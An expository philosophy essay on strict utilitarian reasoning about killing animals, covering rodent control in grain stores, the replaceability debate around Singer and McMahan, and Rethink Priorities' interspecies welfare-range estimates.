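# Strictly Utilitarian Reasoning About Animal Deaths, and Whether a Person Can Live by It

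## What it means to decide about animal deaths by adding up harms and benefits

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge actions by how much well-being results. In its strict form, called act utilitarianism, an act is right only if no available alternative produces more total well-being, counting everyone's equally, including that of any animal that can feel. A person who reasons this way about animal deaths estimates how each available act would harm and benefit humans and animals, rather than first asking whether killing is permissible. She then adds up the harms and benefits and chooses the act with the best total, which sometimes involves killing.

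### Rats in a grain store

One example is a household that has rats and keeps its rice in open baskets. Krijger, Gort and colleagues (2020), in *Efficacy of Management and Monitoring Methods to Prevent Post-Harvest Losses*, measured how much stored rice such households in south-eastern Bangladesh lost to rodents. They put a five-kilogram basket of rice next to the family store in ten homes in each of eight villages and weighed it every fortnight. The baskets lost between 13.6% and 16.9% of their rice a month in 2016, but only between 0.6% and 2.2% in 2017, possibly because heavier monsoon floods had reduced the number of rodents.

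The usual remedy is poison, which Rethink Priorities' *The rodent birth control landscape* describes as a frontline tool of rodent control around the world. Most rat poisons are anticoagulants, which stop the blood from clotting. They have to work slowly, because rats soon learn to avoid a bait that makes them ill at once. *Anticoagulant Rodenticides, Islands, and Animal Welfare Accountancy* (Fisher, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) reports that a rat typically looks ill three or four days after first eating the bait, stays ill for three or four more, and dies of internal bleeding six to nine days after first eating it. In one experiment the paper cites, a third of the rats became paralysed. Rats with partial paralysis lay conscious for an average of 11.4 hours before they died.

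A strict utilitarian begins by listing the alternatives, because poisoning the rats has to do at least as well as anything else the household could do, not just more good than harm. Suppose there are four options: leave the rats alone, poison them, set snap traps every night, or buy a steel drum with a lid.

A utilitarian can rule out poison without knowing how much a rat's pain matters compared with a person's, as long as it matters at all. Krijger and colleagues found no statistical difference between poison and daily trapping in the amount of rice saved, and trapping costs less. This evidence is thin, since both methods clearly beat doing nothing only in the wet season of 2016, about two months after they began. The two methods differ much more in how the rats die. In *An assessment of animal welfare impacts* (Baker, Ayers and colleagues, 2022), fifteen specialists scored six ways of killing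 rats. They rated anticoagulants as causing severe to extreme suffering for days, while snap traps caused anywhere from no suffering to extreme suffering, but for seconds to minutes. A separate panel of eight, in *Assessing animal welfare impact of fourteen control and dispatch methods* (De Ruyver, Baert and colleagues, 2023), also put anticoagulants among the worst methods, and warned that a cheap or badly placed snap trap can do far more harm than a good one. With decent traps, then, the household saves about as much rice and causes much less suffering.

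Whether to trap at all is harder. Suppose that ten Norway rats live off the store. Baker and colleagues give a rat's appetite as 25 to 30 grams of food a day, so over a three-month storage season ten rats eat between 22.5 and 27 kilograms. A person in Bangladesh eats roughly half a kilogram of rice a day. Trapping therefore saves 45 to 54 days of rice for one person, at a price of ten dead rats, and it comes out ahead if

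loss from one rat's death (pain included) < about five days' rice for one person.

The figure of ten rats is invented, and the sum leaves out the disease rats carry and the grain they foul. It also assumes that ten deaths are enough. Survivors breed and people have to kill again, which Fisher and colleagues call a "rolling toll". If more rats keep arriving and thirty die in the season, the threshold falls from five days' rice to less than two. In a year like 2017, there might be hardly any rice to save. Five days' rice also matters more to a family that will run out before the harvest than to one with a full store.

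The lidded drum could save the rice without killing anything, and Krijger and colleagues recommend lids along with traps. But drums cost more than baskets, and a rat shut out of one store may starve, or move next door, where somebody else will poison it. A strict utilitarian counts all of this. In *Pests*, a philosopher's study of rodent killing, Fischer looked at non-lethal ways of managing rodent populations and found none particularly promising. Still, a strict utilitarian who can afford the drum and expects it to leave fewer rats suffering would buy it.

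### What goes into the total

The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is a poor guide to utilitarianism, because an act can please the majority and still lower total happiness if the minority loses much more than the majority gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, which makes this point, also splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. Most are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. A few of them matter most for questions about animals.

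One part of this reasoning is aggregation, which means adding different individuals' gains and losses into one total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* describes the method as counting a benefit or harm to any individual the same as an equal benefit or harm to any other, then summing them all. So the family's gain can outweigh the deaths of ten rats, though enough rat deaths could outweigh that gain. The theory has no constraints, which are moral bars on harming an individual that hold even when the harm would produce a better total. It also doesn't matter in itself who does the killing, so the utilitarian counts both a rat that dies in the trap and a rat that starves outside the drum as losses, and compares them by how bad each death is.

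Utilitarians disagree about what to add up. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the one who lives it. A hedonist counts the days of bleeding, and also whatever pleasures the rat would have had if it had lived. Preference utilitarianism counts satisfied and frustrated desires instead. It can treat killing quite differently, as Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, explains: an animal that has no desires about its future loses nothing that it wanted when someone kills it instantly and without pain. (Hedonists have their own route to a similar result, the claim that a new animal with an equally good life can make good the loss of the old one.)

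Neither measure is easy to apply. Preferences can be mistaken. The *Consequentialism* entry gives the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of acid, believing it is beer. Similarly, a rat wants the poisoned bait in a bait box, but nobody would count eating it as a benefit. The strength of preferences is also hard to compare. If two people want opposite things, their choices show what each prefers but not whose preference is stronger. Comparing a rat's preference with a householder's is harder still, since the rat cannot describe what it wants.

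The last choice is whether luck can make an act wrong. Suppose the householder sets a good trap in the right place and it still breaks a rat's leg. Some utilitarians judge by what actually happens and would call her act wrong but blameless. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020), most consequentialists go by what the agent could see at the time. Anyone who has to decide beforehand can only go by the likely consequences.

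### Bentham and Singer

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who set out classic utilitarianism in 1789, included animals in the calculation from the start. The question, he wrote, is not whether they can reason or talk but whether they can suffer. In the often overlooked sentences around this much-quoted line, he objected to tormenting animals but not to eating them or killing those that "molest us", because he thought that they are never the worse for being dead. The dissertation *Bentham on the Moral and Legal Status of Animals* accordingly discusses his views on causing pain and his views on killing in separate chapters. Applied to the grain store, his position permits the snap trap, counts heavily against the poison, and gives no weight to the deaths themselves, a judgment many later utilitarians reject.

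The modern version owes most to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, states the only principle of equality he holds, which is that the interests of every being affected by an action count, and get the same weight as the like interests of any other being. This requires equal consideration but not equal treatment. A rat and a person in equal pain have equal claims to relief, but one may lose more than the other by dying. Singer (1997), in *Neither human nor natural*, grants that humans and other animals differ in their capacities and that the difference affects what we may do to them. The principle does rule out giving a being's interests less weight because of its species or the category we put it in. *The ethics of rodent control* starts from an example of this unequal weighting. Western societies set conditions on what a scientist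 may do to a rat but often let a pest controller kill one inhumanely, whereas a utilitarian would give the like interests of both rats the same weight.

Singer's paper also shows how a utilitarian makes this kind of calculation. Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended animal rights, had objected that nobody could say whether the suffering on factory farms outweighs the pleasure of eating meat and the livelihoods that depend on it. Singer conceded that he had not done all the sums, but he argued that the animals suffer greatly, while meat-eaters who change their diet lose only the difference in pleasure between a meal with meat and one without, which is small if the meatless meal is cooked well. Farmers and their workers would lose more, but only once, whereas the suffering continues for as long as the farms do. He gave no numbers because he thought the difference was so large that he didn't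 need them. The choice between poison and snap traps is a similar case.

Singer also accepted that different facts would lead to a different answer. When the philosopher Cora Diamond remarked that a vegetarian of his sort should be perfectly happy to eat a lamb that a car had just hit, he asked what was curious about that.

### Four things every calculation needs

Where the comparison is closer, a person adding up harms and benefits needs a value for the death itself, apart from any pain beforehand. That value could be zero, as Bentham held, or all the happiness the animal would have had. She also needs a scale for comparing losses across species, such as a rat's and a person's. And she needs to estimate how many deaths her choice causes, which is rarely the number she can see. If there are ten rats in the store, poisoning may kill thirty over the season, along with the owls and cats that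 eat the poisoned ones. In a study of rodent control, Fischer has to supply both a scale and a count before reaching any verdict.

Finally, she needs a rule for adding up harms and benefits. The strict utilitarian simply sums them, without giving extra weight to the worst off, but she must still decide whose welfare to include. On the total view, adding a happy individual to the world is a gain, just as making an existing one happier is. On the prior-existence view, only the welfare of those who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, counts. The choice between these views matters for the grain store because rats breed fast. If the rats in the litters that trapping prevents would have had lives worth living, preventing them is a loss on the total view but not on the prior-existence view.

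### What makes an act right, and how to decide

It does not yet follow that the householder should calculate harms and benefits before acting. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who call the theory unworkable confuse a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone consults it when acting. A decision procedure is the method a person uses to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of golfers, who do not work out the forces before they swing, even though the laws of physics govern the ball's flight. Similarly, an investor who cares only about total return may still do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone.

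The classic utilitarians held this view themselves. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through his calculation before every moral judgment, and his nineteenth-century successors, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, thought much the same. Their reason is itself utilitarian. People who calculate make mistakes, often in their own favour, and when calculating leads to worse results, the theory's criterion makes it wrong to calculate. The householder might do better with a policy of keeping the lid on, setting good traps if the rats get in anyway, and never using poison. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) classes views that separate the criterion from the procedure as indirect utilitarianism. The best-known is two-level utilitarianism, in which people live by fixed rules and calculate only to choose, revise or occasionally override them.

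Opponents reply that a theory which tells people not to use it refutes itself, or at least no longer has any use. The index fund example shows that such a theory doesn't refute itself, and its criterion can still help people choose among policies and fix the ones that work badly. Hooker raises a harder problem in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*. He agrees that rules should dominate people's decisions, but thinks it can be problematic to prescribe rules and then deny them any part in what makes acts right. For example, if poison really would have produced the better total on one particular night, the householder who kept to her policy decided exactly as the theory recommends but acted wrongly by its criterion.

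"I am a strict utilitarian about animals" can mean two things. It can express a belief about what makes killing right or wrong, which a person can hold without ever adding up harms and benefits. It can also describe a way of life in which the person decides which animals die by doing that sum in each case. Most people would find the second alarming, and the question of whether anyone could keep it up matters most there.

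### Whether a person can live by it

Whether the theory is true and whether a person can live by it are separate questions. A true criterion might be useless as a daily guide, and plenty of people live comfortably by false ones. Arguments about truth turn on cases, principles and intuitions. Arguments about living by the theory turn largely on facts about what people can find out, put up with and admit to. Four working tests will serve for these. They are home-made, not borrowed from the philosophers above:

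1. A person can do the calculation with information that she can actually get.
2. Its answers survive small changes in the assumptions.
3. She can act on it for decades without giving up or breaking down.
4. She can do so openly, while keeping her attachments and other people's trust.

The choice between poison and traps does well on the first two tests, because the published evidence is enough to go on and the answer stays the same across a huge range of views about how much rats matter. The choice between trapping and leaving the rats alone does badly on both. Nobody knows how many rats will arrive, and tripling the number of deaths cut the acceptable loss per rat by two thirds.

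Repetition is the problem for the third test. Rats come back, and De Ruyver and colleagues warn that a method that only removes the surplus becomes "sustainable killing", with no end to it. They also cite interviews in which almost half of the Dutch pest controllers said they found it difficult to weigh animal interests against human ones. These people kill rodents for a living and, if anyone gets used to it, they presumably have.

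A utilitarian may be most tempted to drop the fourth test. Sidgwick suggested that an elite who calculate better than other people might follow the utilitarian method in secret, as an esoteric morality. That might produce the best total, but it would fail this test, because a person who has to hide how she decides cannot also have friends who know what to expect of her. Critics have long said that a utilitarian makes a poor friend in any case, since a friend gives extra weight to her friends and the theory gives everyone the same weight. The same conflict arises with animals, because the householder's own cat, which she feeds and has named, gets no more weight in the sum than a similar animal she has never met.

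## How much is lost when an animal dies without pain

Suppose a farmer has a hen with four good years ahead of her. He kills her in her sleep and replaces her with a young hen who will also have four good years. He has room for only one, so he would not have hatched the second hen if he had kept the first. Neither hen suffers, and nobody else gains or loses. To judge the farmer, a strict utilitarian has to decide how much is lost when a hen dies without pain, and whether a new hen's life can make up for that loss.

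### What the first hen loses

A hedonist measures the loss from a painless death as the pleasure the animal would still have had, minus the pain. The first hen therefore loses four good years. If she had been facing four years of incurable illness, her death would be a gain by the same calculation.

Bentham was a hedonist, but he thought an animal loses nothing when we kill it painlessly. Delon, in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, quotes his reasons, which are that animals do not dread a distant misery as people do, and that the death we give them is usually quicker and less painful than the one they would meet in nature. Both reasons concern suffering and leave out the pleasures a hen would have had if she had lived. A hedonist who counts a living hen's pleasures needs a further reason to ignore those.

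The hedonist's case against killing people is of the same kind but includes more harms. Murder takes away a person's future pleasures, and it also causes grief and frightens the neighbours. Bentham thought this fear was the main objection to it. *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (Zuolo, 2016) quotes a 2014 book in which Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer likewise point to other people's unhappiness and anxiety to explain why killing a human is generally worse than killing an animal.

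A preference utilitarian asks instead what the hen wanted. Singer describes an animal that is conscious but has no idea of itself as lasting through time. It expects nothing when it falls asleep and does not know when it wakes that it existed before. If someone kills such animals in their sleep and creates others in their place, then to the animals' own awareness it is as if the first ones had slept and woken up. A person, though, goes to sleep wanting to finish her studies or have children, and killing her thwarts those desires.

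Hens probably fall in between. Allegri (2025), in *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics*, cites research in which chickens learned to wait 22 seconds before pecking a coloured button, which earned them more food than pecking at once. The philosopher Lori Gruen, commenting on Singer's chapter, argued that an animal needs no concept of death to have a stake in staying alive. A cow walking towards better grass wants to get there, and she never will if someone kills her on the way. Singer (2011) accepted in his reply, in *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals*, that foresight comes in degrees. He wrote that killing an animal with some foresight is wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future.

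Twenty-two seconds is far less than four years, so a preference utilitarian who takes the experiment at face value should blame the farmer somewhat for thwarting the hen's wants, but not for the loss of all the time she would have lived.

### Whether the second hen makes up for it

On the total view, the second hen's years count exactly as the first hen's do. In good years, the hedonist's sum is

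−4 (first hen) + 4 (second hen) = 0

and the farmer has done no harm. On the prior-existence view, the second hen's years stay out of the sum, because she will exist only if he kills the first. That leaves a loss of four years.

On the total view, it also doesn't matter how the years are divided among animals. Allegri gives the life of a factory-farmed meat chicken as seven weeks, about a fiftieth of its natural span. Thirty such lives add up to four years. If every week were as good as a week of the first hen's life, which is certainly not the case on a factory farm, thirty short lives and thirty deaths would be just as good as the rest of hers.

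No fact about hens can settle which sum is right. A person could know exactly how long the first hen would have lived, and how much she would have enjoyed it, and still not know whether the farmer has destroyed four good years or none. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to live by the calculation, because its answer is supposed to stay the same when the assumptions change modestly.

Many people will side with the first hen, and so with the prior-existence view. But as Delon points out, that view gives a breeder no direct reason not to breed a chick with a genetic defect that will make her whole life painful. The chick will exist only if he breeds her, so her suffering does not count when he decides. Once she has hatched, her pain counts like any other animal's, and he ought to relieve it.

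The obvious fix is to count the misery of possible animals but not their happiness. Most people think roughly this way about children. They believe it is wrong to conceive a child who will only suffer, but that nobody has a duty to conceive a happy one. But if a miserable life counts against creating someone, it is hard to see why a happy life should not count in favour.

Singer once considered solving the problem differently, by applying the total view to animals that are not self-conscious and the prior-existence view to those that are. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995), he dropped this idea in the second edition of his textbook *Practical Ethics*. He had come to think that preference utilitarianism could separate the two groups by itself.

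### Singer's replaceability argument

The idea that a new animal can make up for the death of an old one began as a defence of eating pigs. The British essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in 1896 that "the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon", since without that demand there would be no pigs. He thought the pig did well out of this arrangement, even though it died young. Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animals, called this the logic of the larder. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, quotes Salt's reply that slave-breeders had used the same argument, and that cannibals who bred their victims to eat could use it too. Salt also thought it was nonsense to compare existing with never existing, because someone has to exist before anything can be better or worse for them.

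Singer sided with Salt in 1975. By 1979 he had changed his mind, according to Delon, under the influence of the philosopher Derek Parfit. His argument starts from an animal with no desires about its future. Its painless death removes only some pleasure from the world, and pleasure is equally good whichever animal feels it. Creating a happy animal is good, or else it would be hard to explain why creating a miserable one is bad. So if a new animal replaces the dead one and has at least as much pleasure as the dead one would have had, nothing is lost. Philosophers call this claim replaceability.

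Singer did not offer the replaceability argument as a general defence of eating meat. It doesn't justify factory farming, because he thinks those animals' lives are more of a burden to them than a benefit. The argument also applies to humans with the same mental abilities as the animals. He imagines parents who order a clone of each newborn child, genetically altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily in comfortable nurseries until surgeons painlessly kill them for their organs. The fees pay for the next batch, so Stephen's point would apply here too, since the clones benefit from the demand for organs that brings them into existence. Anyone who accepts the argument for hens but rejects it for the clones needs a reason other than species.

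Parfit influenced Singer with two cases. One woman is pregnant with a child who has a defect, which she could cure by taking a harmless pill. Another is about to conceive a child with the same defect, which she could avoid by waiting three months and having a different child. Neither woman acts, and most people think they do equally wrong, although only the first has made her child worse off. The second woman's child has a life worth living and would never have existed if she had waited. This is the non-identity problem. Singer took it to show that what happens to individuals who exist only because of our choices can matter as much as what happens to those who exist anyway, so the second hen's four years count again.

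### Hart's challenge and the moral ledger

A preference utilitarian seems able to say that hens are replaceable and people are not, because people want to go on living. H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, doubted this when he reviewed the first edition of *Practical Ethics*. Preference utilitarians still aim to maximise the satisfaction of preferences. If other people's preferences can outweigh one person's desire to live, Hart asked, why can't new preferences created to replace that desire outweigh it too? If someone kills a person who wants to live and creates another who wants it just as much, the amount of satisfied desire is unchanged.

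Singer replied that satisfying a desire someone already has is good, but creating a desire in order to satisfy it is not. Nobody makes himself thirsty because there is plenty of water in the house. People do take a walk to work up an appetite for a good dinner, but only because they already want the extra pleasure. He compared a new desire to a debit in a ledger, which its satisfaction merely cancels. If a desire to live counts as one unit, the killing and the replacement come to

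−1 (the first person's thwarted desire) + (−1 + 1) (the second person's desire, created and then satisfied) = −1

and the first person's death remains unpaid for. A hen without desires about her future leaves no such debit behind.

This debit view also explains why it is wrong to create a miserable child but neutral to create a happy one. But even the best life ends with a few unsatisfied desires, which count as debits, so the view implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid this result, Singer added a second kind of value, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. He argued that a universe full of people with rich and loving lives is better than one with no sentient life, and that a universe containing only happy sheep is too. He acknowledged the drawback that a theory with two kinds of value needs a way to trade them off.

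Singer conceded more in his replies to commentators. The legal philosopher Leslie Francis pointed out that for a utilitarian, enough credits must be able to outweigh a debit. Singer agreed. He had meant only that an equally good new life does not balance the thwarted desire, though a much better one might.

### McMahan's objections

The fullest attack on this reply comes from Jeff McMahan, an Oxford philosopher who thinks Singer is partly right about animals. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, starts with thirst, which is what Bernard Williams called a conditional desire because it matters only if the person is going to stay alive anyway. Categorical desires, such as wanting to write a book or to see a daughter grow up, give someone a reason to stay alive. The debit view accounts well for thirst but poorly for categorical desires.

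People begin life with no desires. If each desire they acquire is a debit and satisfying it only returns them to zero, then a person who gets everything she wants has gained nothing, and a person who misses even one thing is worse off than if she had never existed. Judged by preferences alone, no life could be worth living. A believable preference theory therefore has to treat the growth and satisfaction of a categorical desire as a positive good. But if it is good in someone who already exists, it should also be good in someone we create, and then Hart's challenge stands.

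Singer's second kind of value does not help. Anyone who has a child creates a person who will have many unsatisfied desires. If the happiness in the child's life can outweigh those frustrated desires, then the happiness of one or more new people can also outweigh an existing person's desire to live, and people are replaceable after all. If no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated desire, then people are not replaceable, but it is wrong to have children.

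McMahan considers a way out: counting the satisfaction of new desires as good only for those who exist or will exist anyway. But this is the prior-existence view again, and it has the same problem with the miserable chick. He concludes that whether people are replaceable depends on whether the theory counts the good in lives we create, not on the choice between pleasure and preferences, which Singer had thought decisive.

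Singer has since moved to hedonism. McMahan finds Singer's later discussion of replaceability brief and inconclusive, while Delon lists Singer among those who accept replaceability for people as well as animals. On the total view, a hedonist has little choice but to accept it for both. Killing people has worse side effects, and their lives may contain more happiness, but enough new happiness would make up for both losses.

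McMahan argues that Parfit's example of the two women does not support replaceability either. The second woman will have one child whatever she decides, which Parfit called a Same Number Choice. The farmer faces a Different Number Choice, because one hen exists if he spares her and two exist, one after the other, if he doesn't. To show that this difference matters, McMahan compares saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, with creating a new person who will live to sixty. Both add sixty years of life. Hardly anyone thinks the reason to create the new person is as strong as the reason to save the existing one, and Parfit never said it was.

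This takes away one reason for Singer's conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false. Someone who holds the total view can answer that the twenty-year-old's plans, friends and parents account for the difference. The farmer's hen does not plan far ahead, so anyone who denies that she is replaceable needs to explain what she herself would lose.

McMahan argues that the strength of an individual's present interest in a future good depends on how good it will be and how closely the individual's mind now is connected with its mind then. Memories, intentions and lasting character traits strengthen this connection. If a woman and a hen would each enjoy the same warm afternoon next year, the woman has the stronger interest in it today because much more of her present mind will carry through to then.

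However, an animal whose only link with its future is that the same consciousness continues still has some interest in living, though a very weak one. McMahan borrows a thought experiment from Williams in which a person learns that all her memories, beliefs and desires will disappear over the next hour, while her brain stays conscious, and that someone will then torture her body. It seems reasonable for her to be afraid, even though only continued consciousness links her to the person who will be tortured.

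McMahan agrees with Singer that there is a reason to create happy individuals, but he thinks it is weaker than the reason to give the same benefit to someone who already has an interest in it. On this view, the reasons seem to be slightly against the farmer killing one hen with four years left to live and replacing her with another who will live four years. They could favor the killing if the second hen would have a clearly better life. This verdict is more plausible than either −4 or 0, but it is harder to calculate because nobody has measured how closely a hen is connected to her future self four years later, or how much less a created life should count than a continued one.

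Even this does not rule out killing a person to create other happy lives. If creating happy lives counts at all, creating enough of them outweighs any one person's interest in living. Partly for this reason, McMahan rejects utilitarianism and adds constraints against killing, which he thinks are weaker for animals than for people. A strict utilitarian can accept his account of what the hen loses, but not the constraints.

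### Two other ways to avoid replacement

Some utilitarians think they can reject replaceability without giving up utilitarianism. In *Killing Happy Animals*, Višak revives Salt's point in a more careful form. An animal that never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so coming into existence cannot be better for it than not existing. The second hen therefore gets no benefit from coming into existence that could make up for what the first one lost.

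R. M. Hare, Singer's mentor at Oxford, thought it made sense to compare existing with not existing. Happy people are glad they exist, and Hare said he would rather live as a trout on a small English fish farm than as almost any wild fish, or than not exist. Delon reports the objection that this shows only what existing beings prefer. If the trout is glad to be alive, that counts at least as much against killing it as it does in favor of bringing it into existence.

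A better reply to Višak is that if existence cannot be a benefit, it cannot be a harm either, so on Višak's view a chick in constant pain is no worse off for having hatched. Heikkinen finds this very hard to defend, because it is easy to imagine a life worse than none. Several philosophers, including McMahan, suggest a middle position in which existence can be good or bad for an animal without being better or worse for it than nonexistence. On this position, the breeder can harm the chick by bringing it into existence, and the farmer can do the second hen some good in the same way. Philosophers still dispute whether that kind of good can make up for a death.

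Miguel's objection in *Against Animal Replaceability* is about causes rather than the theory of value. In 2017 somebody shot a lynx that had escaped from an animal park in Wales. If another lynx had been born at the park soon afterwards, its happy life would not have made the shooting right, because it would have been born anyway. To compensate for a killing, a new life has to be a consequence of the killing. Miguel then argues that it never is. Killing one hen does not produce another. The farmer also has to get an egg, keep it warm and feed the chick, so the second hen's life is a consequence of the whole series of actions. Miguel proposes as a general rule that the consequences of a series of actions are not consequences of any single action in it.

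Miguel's rule has some independent appeal. Suppose a man decides to murder a stranger if you rescue someone from drowning. It seems odd that his decision could make your rescue wrong, and under the rule it can't.

One objection is that a farmer could install a machine that kills one hen and hatches another at the press of a button. Miguel answers that installing the machine is a further action, so the rule still applies. A harder objection to answer is that the farmer could judge his plan as a whole. He can choose between keeping the first hen and carrying out the entire replacement, and on the total view those options are equally good. Miguel replies that nobody can choose a series that includes other people's actions, and that a good series might still contain a wrong act. The first reply doesn't apply to a farmer who does everything himself, and the second needs an account of how the parts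 of a plan relate to the whole, which Miguel admits is missing.

The rule would also excuse too much. A shop that sells poison to a household with rats kills nothing unless the householder puts the poison out, so under the rule the rats' deaths are not a consequence of the sale. Likewise, the caging of hens would not be a consequence of buying battery eggs, because the shopper does not cage them. Singer's utilitarian case for vegetarianism depends on tracing harm through other people's decisions, so a utilitarian who adopted Miguel's rule to save the first hen would have to give up that case.

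### Whether eating animals does them a favour

In *Our Moral Duty to Eat Meat*, Zangwill (2021) makes a stronger version of Stephen's argument. He claims that eating meat is a duty when it is part of a practice that has benefited animals. Domestic animals exist in large numbers only because people eat them, and if they have good lives, he argues, the practice has benefited them greatly. He imagines a farm animal that is given speech for an hour and objects to its slaughter. He says it would be a selfish free rider, because it has enjoyed the benefits of an arrangement it now wants to escape.

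The duty covers only animals with good lives, which Zangwill estimates make up at least 5% of meat production. Kappes (2022), in *Feeding Trolls*, complains that Zangwill offers little evidence for this figure beyond a remark about sheep grazing in New Zealand, and that he often writes as though he had defended meat in general. Kappes also objects that Zangwill ignores both the badness of killing and arrangements that would be better for the animals, such as keeping them without slaughtering them.

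A strict utilitarian cannot use Zangwill's argument as it stands, and he himself says it is not consequentialist. It rests on history, and what farming did for a hen's ancestors adds nothing to the total good a choice produces now. If she holds the total view, she can use the premise that a good life is worth creating, but she then has to ask whether the same land and money could do more good in another way. Singer notes that, except where land is suitable only for pasture, it would support more people if it were used to grow plants for them to eat. Heikkinen cites a similar argument by Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan that buying meat is very unlikely to be the most effective way of turning resources into welfare. And if someone would pay to keep the hen until she died of old age, killing her would lose four years of life and gain nothing.

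### The farmer and the shopper

Most people who eat chicken never kill one, and Podgorski argues in *The Diner's Defence* that this matters. He grants that animals have the same moral status as people, that death is as bad for them as for us, and that one animal's life cannot make up for another's death. He does not give the usual reason, that shoppers are blameless because someone else does the killing, nor does he claim that their purchases have no effect.

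His argument depends on what each party could have done for a particular animal. Suppose a farmer breeds a pig called Dickey because demand for pork has risen. Once Dickey is alive, the farmer could give him more room and let him live. A shopper could only choose, before Dickey was bred, whether to buy pork, and if she had not bought it, he would never have existed. So if Dickey's life is worth living, he has a complaint against the farmer but not against the shopper.

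Podgorski tests this on a human case. An infallible oracle tells you that if you buy a bar of chocolate, a remote chain of events will lead to the birth of a boy named Theodore. His family will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to have lived. Podgorski thinks you may buy the chocolate. If Theodore were going to exist anyway and your purchase only added to the abuse, buying it would plainly be wrong.

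The defence covers less meat than it might seem to. It excludes animals whose lives are worse than no life at all, and Podgorski counts American battery hens among them, some of which have as little as 67 square inches of space each. His best candidates for the defence are beef cattle, which typically graze for about half their lives. Heikkinen adds that dairy is harder to defend than meat. A dairy cow first calves at about two and may go on producing milk until she is four to six, so there is time for continued demand to lead the farmer to make her pregnant again. People who buy milk therefore harm cows that already exist. Heikkinen also says a person might be entitled to eat a sausage roll for breakfast but obliged to vote for a ban on slaughter that afternoon, because the ban would save pigs that are already alive.

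Heikkinen objects mainly that the argument permits far too much. On an imagined automated farm, a shopper's click prints a fertilised egg, and the chicken grows so fast that its heart gives out after a few weeks. Its life is painful but just worth living, no farmer mistreats it, and nobody could have given that same chicken a better life. On a second imagined farm, children are bred for their kidneys, well cared for, and certain to die at seven. Neither the chickens nor the children would have a complaint against anyone. Heikkinen takes our horror at the second farm as a reason to reject the argument, and would sooner give up the verdict about Theodore. One could instead say that the farm uses children as a means while the chocolate buyer does not, but if animals have equal status, that would count against eating them too.

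Podgorski's argument is about complaints, whereas a strict utilitarian compares totals. Even after finding that a hen's life is better than nothing, she has to compare the purchase with everything else she could do with the money, including buying from a better farm.

The result is stranger on the prior-existence view, where hens that hatch only because of the shopper's order do not count when she places it, whether they will live in a meadow or in a battery cage. On this view, a farmer who kills one contented hen causes a loss of four years, yet the shopper has no direct reason to avoid eggs from miserable hens. To refuse battery eggs for the sake of the hens that would lay them, she has to count animals that do not exist yet, and if she counts their misery, she needs a reason not to count their happiness too.

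## Putting deaths of different species on one scale

If a hen and a cow each die with four good years ahead of them, one death may still be worse than the other, because a good year may be better for one animal than for the other. A strict utilitarian who has to choose between the two deaths therefore needs an exchange rate between a good year for a hen and a good year for a cow.

People who refuse to set a rate still make the comparison through their choices. One cow yields about as much meat as 200 chickens, so a family that gives up beef for chicken causes many more deaths. If the family thinks the switch did animals no harm, it must think that the deaths of 200 chickens are no worse than the death of one cow. The *Moral Weight Explainer* makes the same point about charity funders, who compare chickens with shrimp when they choose which to help, even if no one writes the comparison down.

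Singer's principle of equal consideration counts equally intense pains equally, but it does not give an exchange rate between species. As Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* points out, it leaves open whether a chicken can feel anything as intensely as a person can. Animal welfare science has no ready answer either. If a pig screams after an injury and a sheep stands quietly after the same one, the pig may be in more pain, or pigs may just make more noise about the same amount of pain. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, calls this underdetermination, because the same data fit both explanations. The problem also arises between two pigs, but across species there is less reason to assume that the same behaviour means the same feeling.

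### Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

The most developed attempt at an exchange rate is the Moral Weight Project, which Rethink Priorities ran from 2021 to 2023 under Fischer, the philosopher who also studied rodent killing. It estimates each species' welfare range, the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel at one time, as a fraction of the human range. (The "best" human state here is the average welfare of a person in full health, not ecstasy.)

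The project makes three important assumptions. The first is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain count. The second is that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species, which a strict utilitarian believes anyway. The third, which the researchers use when they convert ranges into gains and losses, is that each animal can feel as good as it can feel bad. For example, the human range might run from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5. If chickens could suffer more intensely than they could feel pleasure, their range might run from −9 to 1 instead. It would still be ten points wide, but losing a year of the best possible chicken life would count for a fifth as much, and losing a year of the worst would count for almost twice as much.

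Nobody can measure how intense a chicken's pain is, so the team started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. On some theories they help an animal learn, and on others they let it weigh different kinds of options, such as food against danger. The researchers then looked for traits connected with these functions. For eleven farmed species, *The Welfare Range Table* covers more than 90 such traits, including memory, curiosity, parental care, and whether painkillers change an animal's behaviour after an injury.

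The researchers scored each trait by how likely the species was to have it. "Lean yes", for example, meant a probability between 50% and 75%. When nobody had studied a trait in a species, they treated it as absent. They gave humans the full score for every trait.

Because no one knows how such traits add up to intensity of feeling, the team combined them in nine models and weighted the models equally. One model counted every trait equally. Another left out social traits, and a third gave most weight to signs of pleasure and pain. Two cubed the scores, which widens the gaps between species, and one used neuron counts instead of behaviour. A computer sampled from the nine models thousands of times, using different values for the uncertain traits on each run.

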